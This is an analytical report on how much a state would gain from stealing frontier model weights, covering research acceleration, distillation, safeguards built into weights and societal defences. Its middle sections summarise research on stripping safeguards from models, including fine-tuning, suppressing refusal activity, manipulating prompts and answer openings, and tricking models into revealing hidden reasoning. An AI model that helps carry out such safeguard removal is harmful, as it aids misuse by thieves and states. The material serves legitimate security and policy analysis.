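They estimated the first quantity at about one, because methods and research effort had both been growing roughly threefold a year. For the third, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training becomes 2.7 times more efficient. Dividing one by 6.5 gives about 0.15, so acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

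Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing two Claude models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high.

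The result depends heavily on how fast methods are improving, and published estimates vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list, but do not use, an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which 9 per cent would exceed. But technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is about 4 per cent per point, well below either threshold. The evidence narrowly favours the view that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself.

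A large gain on one task may do little to speed up research as a whole. The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But if writing code took up a third of research time and went eight times faster, research as a whole would go only about 1.4 times faster. In tests, recent models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems. Models are also getting better at choosing what to try next. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

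A state that stole one of these models would therefore probably be closer to the first line of the table than to the second, but that could change quickly. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 per cent that growth in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave it 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

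Waiting until AI progress visibly speeds up before worrying about theft may also be a mistake. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above one, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. A developer can cross this threshold before anyone notices faster progress, and the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of capability.

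How much theft adds depends on how well improvements carry over into the next model and how long each generation takes to build. A state that stole the weights could do worse than the developer on both counts. Without the developer's training methods, it might fail to turn the stolen model's discoveries into a better successor, and with fewer chips, each attempt would take longer. So the same weights could start runaway progress in one country but only a modest improvement in another.

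A shortage of chips may also limit how much a thief gains from better training methods, since some research finds that these help large training runs more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that methods for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, improvements past a certain point are useless to a developer without enough chips to exploit them, and stolen research labour would soon stop helping a state with few chips. But companies may have found methods that suit large runs simply because they do large runs. A state could tell a stolen model to look for methods that suit its own smaller supply of chips.

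The developer can also sell access to a better model and spend the income on more chips to help train the next one. A thief that has to hide its copy cannot earn money from it as easily.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of a state stealing a model for research is fictional. In *AI 2027*, the American company OpenBrain builds a model, Agent-2, which it uses for its own research and doesn't release to the public. Chinese spies have been inside the company for years and already know many of its methods. In February 2027, China's leaders order them to steal the model's weights.

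The thieves use the login of an employee with administrator rights, who may be willing, coerced or unaware. They extract encryption keys by exploiting signals that leak from the hardware, then copy the roughly three-terabyte file in pieces. Around 25 servers each send out about 4 per cent of it, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in traffic. The transfer takes less than two hours, and one of OpenBrain's AI monitors detects it too late to stop it.

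The stolen copy does not speed up Chinese research immediately, because DeepCent, the leading Chinese company in the story, first has to scramble to get Agent-2 running efficiently. By then, 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is in a single development zone, so DeepCent has the computing power to run it. Dean assumes that China was about six months behind the best models inside US companies before the theft, and that the theft narrowed the gap considerably.

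OpenBrain soon has a better model, Agent-3, but the scenario is cautious about how much its labour speeds up research. The company runs 200,000 copies, which do as much as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet its methods improve only four times faster than before, because other parts of the research limit progress and extra programmers add less and less. In the formula, a fourfold speed-up from nearly unlimited labour would mean that AI could do about three-quarters of the work.

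Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it began infiltrating the company too late. Its spies regularly steal research methods from American companies, but these are of little use because Russia has no notable advanced AI project of its own.

*AI 2027* cannot show that a theft would have these effects, because its authors chose them. In July 2025, they also pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The scenario is more useful for showing that a valuable theft requires a model the thief cannot get any other way, a company able to use it, and enough chips.

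### Getting the same ability without theft

The best reason to think theft adds little is that states can already get models nearly as good as the ones they would steal. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which is close to Lohn's estimate of half a year. *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about six months for several years. Since China makes the best open-weight models, the two gaps are nearly the same. Any government can download these models, so even a state with no AI industry is only about half a year behind in the models it can use.

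Distillation helps Chinese companies to stay that close. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four ways in which they use American models:

- They have the model write new training material.
- They trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, which American developers try to hide, and train their own models to imitate it.
- They use it to remove errors and poor-quality text from data they already have.
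- They have it grade their own model's attempts at hard problems, so that the model learns which strategies work.

The last method is useful because some answers are hard to check. Any model can confirm a simple sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a program still works properly after being translated into another programming language. All four methods also save chips, because the American company's servers produce the material.

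The campaigns are large. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that, by Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek used to refine its R1 model. CNAS argues that even if the three companies had split the total, each would have had orders of magnitude more than was used for R1. An equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as many tokens, and the shares were far from equal, since MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. These amounts are still very large, and they cover only the campaigns that one company detected.

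Distillers also target new models quickly. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026.

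It is less clear how much this has achieved. The US agencies believe distillation has helped Chinese models catch up and cut the cost of developing them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). But their advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, even though R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 only that August. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain this, but the lists are not a reliable guide to which model contributed what.

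Nobody outside the companies has measured the gains either. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. This could be because they copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or because Chinese companies concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS therefore relies partly on the Chinese companies' behaviour, arguing that they would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it did not work.

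That is a reasonable inference, but distillation may have a smaller effect than people alarmed by it believe. If the gap has stayed near six or seven months through years of distillation, distillation has not closed it. It may have kept the gap from growing, which would also be valuable to China.

Stolen weights would make distillation more effective, because the thief could see all of the model's reasoning. The thief would also avoid the countermeasures that the agencies now recommend. A company that suspects distillation can quietly alter the model's answers or, as Help Net Security notes, send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer. If these measures succeed, Chinese companies will have more reason to want the weights.

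### Models that outsiders cannot use

Open-weight models and distillation are good substitutes for theft only when the developer has released its best model. A company cannot distil a model it cannot query, and the usual estimates of how far rivals lag compare publicly available models. If a developer kept a new model internal for five months, a rival seven months behind the public frontier would be a year behind that model. Nobody outside the companies knows how long this extra delay usually is.

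A longer gap would matter most if AI's share of research rose sharply while the model was still secret. In the earlier example, the gain from a theft grew from about two months to more than two years when AI went from doing half the work to doing nine-tenths of it. Banerjee's hypothetical model, which makes research five times faster, is close to that second case. A company with such a model would have good reason to keep it for its own researchers, so the models most worth stealing might also be the ones states cannot get any other way. Cunningham and colleagues warn that if progress began to sustain its own acceleration, small differences in skill between developers could become large differences in power.

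Mythos, the best-known withheld model, does not seem to have had this effect so far. Anthropic was still limiting access to it when the company's engineers reported their fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues used that estimate, which is probably too high, and still concluded that acceleration was not yet sustaining itself. If China had stolen Mythos in April 2026, it would have gained better hacking tools and some extra research labour, but probably not a lasting increase in the pace of its research.

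Rivals are also trying to get the same benefit from their own models. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 was the first model to assist in its own training, though helping with some of the training is much less than doing most of the research. But if Chinese models take over more of the work each year, a stolen model will have to be well ahead of them to add much.

### Is stolen AI hard to absorb?

Stealing a technology can be easier than learning to use it. Plans for a jet engine do not give a country the factories, materials or experienced workers to build one, and some of what those workers know may never have been written down. On this view, a country gains less from even a successful theft than it hoped.

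The F-35 fighter is a common example in discussions of what China gains from espionage. According to Ladish, the United States spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. Chinese spies broke into some of the less secure companies on the project, moved from there to others, and stole many of the plans, which China used to help build a similar fighter. Ladish uses the example to show how hard it is to keep a determined state out. It is weaker evidence of how well China absorbed the technology, because a similar aircraft may not perform as well and Ladish does not say how many years the plans saved.

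The US case against the telecommunications company Huawei suggests that companies can benefit a good deal from stolen knowledge in a field they already know. According to The Cipher Brief, the Justice Department accused Huawei in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs and gain an advantage over competitors. The accusation is at least plausible, because Huawei already had the engineers and production lines to use such secrets.

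A model differs from both cases because the stolen file is the finished product. The thief does not have to manufacture anything, and every further copy works as well as the first, though running the copies takes computing power. The remaining difficulties are mostly in running the model. Engineers may have to adapt it to chips it was not designed for, write the software that serves it, and connect it to their own code and experiments. The model could help with much of this, since programming is one of its strengths. These problems would probably delay a capable laboratory by weeks or months rather than years.

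The absorption argument is stronger for building the next model, because that takes methods, data and experience that the weights do not contain. Chinese companies already have some of these. They have used American models' answers in several stages of their own training, though Just Security notes that the benefit probably varies with each laboratory's ability to use the data. A company such as DeepSeek or Moonshot could plausibly use a stolen model's output to build a better successor. Russia probably could not, because it has no comparable company.

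## Can safeguards inside the model hinder a state that holds its weights?

A state that got a stolen model running would still face whatever safeguards the developer had trained into the weights. In published tests, attackers removed most such safeguards with very little computing power, which suggests that they would not delay a state for long. The tests used small models, but a state could spend far more than the testers did. The safeguards that best resist removal keep a narrow subject, such as the handling of pathogens, out of the model. They would not remove the skills a state would mostly want, such as programming, planning and research, because the developer put those there on purpose.

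### Refusals and missing knowledge

Refusal training changes what a model does with its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. A thief can therefore undo the training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers measure these attacks in steps, each of which is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary refusal training breaks down after only a handful of steps.

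Unlearning tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. A leading method, RMU, retrains the model so that its internal activity becomes random when it reads hazardous text but stays much the same for ordinary text. The model then does badly on tests of the hazardous subject, but a little fine-tuning brings the knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue that methods applied after the main training struggle to change a model's knowledge deeply, so they tried to keep the knowledge out from the start.

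The researchers used a language model to list telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. A program then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms, which were less than 10 per cent of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked some of them and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training.

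The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the harder of two tests of biothreat knowledge. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models about biothreats with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards had withstood, and the models still showed substantial resistance.

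However, a filtered model can use hazardous information that someone gives it. Filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An unlearning method called circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A state with its own scientific libraries could supply a lot of text.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both kinds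 of filtering worked better on larger models.

In the same experiments, the larger the model, the smaller the share of its original training effort an attacker needed to restore normal medical knowledge. The cost of an attack may therefore grow more slowly than the cost of training, though a larger model could still cost more to attack because its training costs much more.

Filtering has also failed outright in at least one case. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI. How well filtering works seems to depend on details that developers rarely publish, such as how much data they removed.

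### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training takes a different approach, by preparing the model for the attack. The best-known method is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, which Tamirisa and colleagues developed. They applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, as follows:

1. They gave the model an ordinary safeguard that scrambled its handling of hazardous text.
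2. They simulated an attack by putting the model through 64 steps of fine-tuning.
3. They measured how confidently the attacked version predicted hazardous text.
4. They went back to the weights from before the attack and adjusted them so that the same attack would leave the model less certain. At the same time, they trained it to keep its ordinary abilities.
5. They repeated the simulated attack and the adjustment 750 times, varying the attacks.

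In mathematical terms, the training looks for weights that make this sum as small as possible:

4 × (average tamper-resistance loss after an attack) + 1 × (loss on ordinary text)

A loss is a penalty for doing badly at a task. The tamper-resistance loss is high when the attacked model predicts hazardous text confidently. The loss on ordinary text is high when the model predicts it poorly, or when the model's internal activity drifts from what it was before the training. The numbers 4 and 1 set how much each goal counts.

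The choice of penalty mattered. Training to maximize the attacker's errors taught the model to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker recovered in the later ones. Training for uncertainty blocked the simulated attacker at every step.

Tamirisa and colleagues then tried 28 attacks on the finished model. Most ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000. The results for biosecurity come from multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score 25 per cent.

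| | No defence | RMU | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 67.3% | 65.8% | 54.9% |
| Biosecurity knowledge before an attack | 70.5% | 31.2% | 24.0% |
| Biosecurity knowledge after an attack (average) | 70.5% | 57.7% | 31.3% |

TAR was much harder to undo than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 12 points. A company would hesitate to accept that loss in a product it has to sell. TAR also failed against two of the 28 attacks, both of which needed little compute because they trained only a small number of parameters. The version meant to protect refusals did worse, with harmful requests succeeding 63.9 per cent of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5 per cent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

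Tamirisa and colleagues later weakened their main claim for TAR. In the abstract of the 2024 preprint, they wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". In the abstract of the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, they claimed hundreds of steps. They also replaced the statement that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem" with the more modest claim that progress on it is possible.

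The lower figure fits better with what other researchers have found. Casper and colleagues write that developers often report that their defences resist fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, but that the best result to hold up when others tested it is only several hundred steps. Their assessment covers safeguards added by training methods such as TAR and unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison, partly because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

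### Attacks that need no training

Most work on tamper resistance assumes that the attacker will fine-tune the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tested whether attackers need to. It covered three open-weight models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its main training
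- a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a "self-destructive" safeguard, meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harmful purposes

The researchers tried two kinds of attack. One manipulated the model's instructions and the opening of its answer, and the other suppressed the internal activity associated with refusing. Neither involves training the model, so both take less compute than fine-tuning. The attacks made harmful answers substantially more common, even from models with safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

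These attacks make a model answer questions it was trained to refuse, but they cannot supply information it never learned. Filtering that information out of the training data should therefore hold up better against them than refusal training does. Blocking fine-tuning, as the self-destructive safeguard is meant to do, would not be enough against a state, which could still run the stolen model unchanged on as many machines as it had.

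Some reported attacks are less useful than they look, because breaking a safeguard can also damage the model. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for open-weight models, counts only attacks that preserve the model's usefulness. Without that condition, a tester may record a harmful answer from a model too damaged to give practical help. The condition matters even more for a state, which would gain little if removing the model's refusals also removed its programming skill.

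### How much a state could spend

The attack on the filtered models took O'Brien and colleagues about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A biosecurity critique of tamper resistance puts the cost at roughly $200. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They expect enough fine-tuning on enough data to undo any safeguard, so a defence can at most make the work burdensome.

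According to the biosecurity critique, an attacker would train a similar model from scratch once removing a safeguard cost as much, so the cost of training limits how burdensome a safeguard can be. That limit falls over time. Better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, and chips give about 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year. Together, these make training a model of the same performance about 4.2 times cheaper each year, or about 74 times cheaper after three years. A safeguard that should still cost $10,000 to break in three years would therefore have to cost more than $700,000 to break today.

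The critique concerns small groups planning biological attacks. A cost of $10,000 might be a real obstacle for them, but it would not be for a government. If the cost of fine-tuning rises in proportion to a model's size, the fine-tuning that cost $200 on the filtered models would cost about $29,000 on a model with a trillion parameters. A thousand times as much fine-tuning would cost about $29 million, or 3 per cent of the $1 billion budget that RAND imagined for a top-tier theft. These figures are rough, because $200 of fine-tuning did not fully overcome the filtering and nobody has published the same test on a frontier model.

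Tamirisa and colleagues explicitly excluded attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost on removing a safeguard, reasoning that anyone that rich could train their own model without safeguards. This is reasonable for a criminal group, but a state short of chips or training methods might be unable to build an equal model and still have a tenth of the computing power used to train the original.

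A safeguard that took a large fraction of the original training to undo would be a serious obstacle for such a state, and might delay it by months. No published safeguard has been shown to come close. The attack on the filtered models used about one token for every 1,800 in their original training. Filtering was more than ten times as resistant as earlier methods, so another large improvement is possible, but it would have to be much larger than the last one.

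O'Brien and colleagues suspect that an attacker's main bottleneck is good training data rather than computing power, at least for biological knowledge. The tests and documents used in their study cost over $200,000 to make, and material that was actually dangerous would be harder to assemble. A terrorist group might fail to assemble it, but a state with virology institutes already employs people who could write it, and they may know more than the filter removed.

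The engineering is also a weaker barrier than it used to be, because a frontier model could help to remove its own safeguards.

### What a perfect safeguard would leave

All of these costs concern how hard a safeguard is to break. Even a safeguard that no amount of money could defeat would hinder a state only in the uses it covered.

O'Brien and colleagues believe filtering works for biology because the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training data. Filtering does much less to prevent general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, because a model can show these without specialised knowledge. Programming and planning skills are also difficult to filter out. They draw on huge amounts of ordinary text and code, and developers work hard to improve them because customers pay for them.

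A model with no knowledge of pathogens could still translate intercepted messages, run experiments to help develop its successor, or write software to search a hacked database. Filtering out that knowledge would hinder the state's strategic aims slightly, by making the model less useful to a biological weapons programme. A similar filter for nuclear physics might hinder a country without nuclear weapons, but China and Russia have had them for decades.

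Refusal training can cover far more, because a model can be trained to decline almost any request its developer can describe. Claude's refusals to profile Iranian dissidents show that developers think about misuse by governments. But refusals are the easiest safeguard for a thief to remove. They also depend on the model recognising what a request is for. A program that plans deliveries is much the same whether the lorries carry vegetables or artillery shells, and a model that refused to write it would be useless to ordinary customers.

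The claim that safeguards in the weights do little against strategic aims rests on refusals being easy to remove and on filtering, though harder to undo, covering much less of what a state wants than refusals do. A lock that ties the weights to particular hardware, or a hidden trigger, would not be limited to particular subjects.

### Could a developer withhold hacking or research skill?

Cyber skill is the best test of whether a developer could remove a capability a state wants. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* reports that Anthropic experimented with ways to selectively reduce the model's cyber abilities during training, before releasing it in April 2026. The company's announcement, reposted as *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, describes it as the first model weaker than Mythos Preview on which Anthropic would test new cyber safeguards.

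The results were consistent with some success. Based on Anthropic's own evaluation, thezvi judged in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that the new model's cyber skill was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, although its overall abilities had improved. This does not prove that the special training held the skill back, since different skills often improve unevenly. And a model about as good at hacking as its predecessor is still useful for hacking, as the Russian and Chinese groups that used Anthropic's ordinary models found.

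A more systematic method would build the separation into the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose one, called GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. It produces several versions of a model from a single training run. The model has a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on text about virology, for example, the virology module always learns from it, but the core learns from it only some of the time. The knowledge therefore collects mainly in the module, which the developer can later switch off or delete.

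The researchers tested GRAM on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code, using models with up to 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject from the training data. With four subjects, GRAM needed a fifth of the computing power required to train five separate filtered models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports a similar result for biology. Its method, which confines the subject to chosen parameters, removed biology more thoroughly than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge.

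The attacks used to test GRAM were much weaker than a state's would be. They used only about half a million tokens of training material, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a determined attacker would recover part of the missing skill. They also warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

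This is far from removing a model's ability to hack, because the cybersecurity module learned from research papers and the specialised code was Lisp, a programming language rare in ordinary training data. The core kept everything it had learned from mainstream languages. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one, so a developer could not remove that understanding and still sell a good programming assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

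The ability to do AI research would be even harder to remove. A developer could filter out papers on machine learning, but a thief could give the model those papers to read, just as O'Brien and colleagues gave their models passages on biology. Chinese laboratories also have plenty of people who know the field, so they would want a stolen model for its labour, which depends on programming, mathematics and judgement about what to try next. Removing those skills would ruin the model for nearly everyone.

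Even a clean separation would protect only the versions that lacked the skill. In its May system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) described Mythos Preview as its most capable model and concluded that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond it. A thief inside the company could take the stronger model instead of the one on general sale. With GRAM, the complete file contains every module, so a thief who copied it would get all the skills the developer had withheld from customers.

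The developer could avoid this by having no complete version of the model, but it would then lose the skill for its own work. If the model makes research 1.8 times faster, as in the earlier illustration, a developer without the skill would lose nearly ten months' worth of unaided research every year. At 5.3 times faster, it would lose more than four years' worth. The developer's loss therefore grows with what a state would gain from stealing the skill. A company racing against rivals is unlikely to accept that loss.

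Separate versions could still make a theft harder. Companies serve popular models from many data centres, some of them run by partners, and every copy has to be guarded. If the copies for customers lacked the cyber module, the developer could keep the complete model on far fewer machines. This would help only as long as the developer could keep the state away from those machines.

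## Do biodefence and hardened software protect against a state thief?

Retraining a stolen model does not weaken a vaccine stockpile or a repaired web browser. But biodefence would do almost nothing to stop a state from using the model for AI research, surveillance or military planning. Hardened software, which has fewer flaws for attackers to exploit, would make it harder for a state to break into other countries' computers, which is one of the main reasons it would want the model. Break-ins would still be possible, because many intruders don't need a software flaw and many organisations install repairs late.

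### Preparing before a capability spreads

The general case for societal defences starts from the falling cost of AI. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more people can build a capable model, rules for developers cover fewer of those who might do harm. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, therefore recommend adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does while taking as given that it exists and who has it. They list theft among the reasons for it. They divide adaptation into three kinds:

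- Avoidance makes a harmful use more difficult or more costly, for example by keeping attackers away from materials they need.
- Defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example through backup power for hospitals.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner argues that a dangerous ability appears first in a few expensive models and becomes widely available later, often within a couple of years. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer, because governments and companies can see what is coming and prepare for it. Delaying the open release of such models would lengthen the buffer, and so would better forecasts of what the next models can do. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may still be too short or the preparations too difficult.

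For hacking, the buffer may be less than a year. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. A theft would end the buffer immediately for the state that carried it out, but not for anyone else unless that state passed the model on. Preparations could therefore be in time for terrorists but too late for the state.

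### Which attackers the proposals have in view

Toner is mainly concerned with terrorists and novices, such as someone who wants to hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. Society can prepare for attackers like these because the ability needed for such attacks stays the same. Once a city can restart its power grid quickly, it keeps that protection even after many more people learn to attack the grid.

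Toner contrasts such dangers with those that depend on who has the most advanced AI, and says the argument for adaptation buffers does not apply to the latter. Most of a state's strategic aims involve this second kind of danger. For example, a stockpile cannot offset the advantage a rival gains if its research suddenly goes twice as fast.

Bernardi and colleagues also chose a terrorist group for their main example of a cyberattack. They reasoned that such groups may be more willing than states to attack critical infrastructure, because they are less accountable and fear retaliation less. But in another of their examples, a criminal steals files from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign government, which copies the weapon or learns its weaknesses. They suggest remedies such as planting false documents among the real ones and giving staff with unwritten knowledge less reason to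 work for that government. These would hinder a state's military aim, so societal defences can be aimed at states as well as terrorists.

### Screening, detection, vaccines and protective equipment

A biological attacker has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it. If the pathogen is contagious, the first victims then infect others. Toner, who is not a biosecurity expert, sketches possible defences that interrupt this sequence at different points.

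The earliest defence is DNA-synthesis screening, in which a company that makes synthetic DNA compares each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checks who the customer is. This can stop a person who has instructions from an AI model but no way to make the material. It works only if the attacker needs a supplier that screens. A state laboratory could own a synthesiser, order from a company its government controls, or take the pathogen from a national collection. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, and a state willing to do that is unlikely to give up because a supplier refuses its order.

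Even against terrorists, screening works only if almost every supplier takes part, because one careless company is enough to supply them. Toner cited the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of the right policy. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

Detection systems look for signs of an outbreak, such as unusual clusters of illness or traces of a pathogen in waste water. They help only after the release, by giving doctors and officials more time to respond. They work the same way whether a terrorist, an army or a laboratory accident caused the outbreak. They are less useful against diseases like anthrax, which do not normally spread from person to person, because most victims have been exposed before anyone falls ill.

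Toner favours vaccines, drugs and protective equipment that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine or broad-spectrum antivirals, along with factories that could quickly produce whatever an outbreak required. These would offer some protection against a state's biological weapon, and a government that expected few casualties would have less reason to build one. But a state could study the available vaccines, choose a pathogen they did not cover and protect its own troops. A well-fitting mask would be harder to evade, because it filters particles regardless of which virus they carry.

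Biodefence therefore helps against a state that wants a biological weapon, although screening would do little. Biodefence does not protect against the other uses a state would have for a stolen model.

### Finding flaws before the thief does

Hackers often enter a network through a flaw in its software. A patch, or repair from the software's maker, keeps both criminals and spies from using that flaw. The Chinese and Russian groups that Anthropic caught using Claude were seeking other countries' secrets, which is a strategic aim. Patching makes those secrets harder to steal, so it is an exception to the claim that theft-robust safeguards do little against strategic aims.

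The exception matters most if defenders find the flaws first. The best-known attempt is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview. Within about a month, they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

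This kind of early access is particularly useful against theft because defenders search with the same model that the thief would take. If they find a flaw in April and repair it everywhere by October, a state that steals the model in October gains nothing from finding it again. The state might still find other flaws by searching for longer or by training the model further. It is unclear how much two such searches would overlap. By November, Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 of its findings as duplicates, only about 4 per cent of the total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes the increase in duplicates to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Two searches with the same model would probably overlap more.

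Mozilla's work on Firefox is good evidence that hardening can work. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies using Anthropic's security product with a less capable model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In both cases the organisations were repairing their own code, so they did not have to persuade anyone else to fix it.

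### From a discovered flaw to a patch

Progress is much slower with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. Companies and governments rely on it heavily, but volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic has used Claude models to search for flaws in this software and publishes the results on a dashboard. In this table, the May figures for reports and patches come from a copy of the dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

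| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Some of the reports are wrong, so the true backlog is smaller. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 per cent. However, Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without this check, and maintainers have rejected some of those. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner by November. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

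VulnCheck, a security company, calls the project's record "a staggering failure". It counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and only 15 of those were new since early September. The ledger probably lags behind the repairs, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, but even the dashboard's 629 is small after seven months. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442, and infers that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number of exploited flaws is weak evidence about states, because a spy service that uses a flaw carefully may go unnoticed for years, and timely repairs would also keep the number low.

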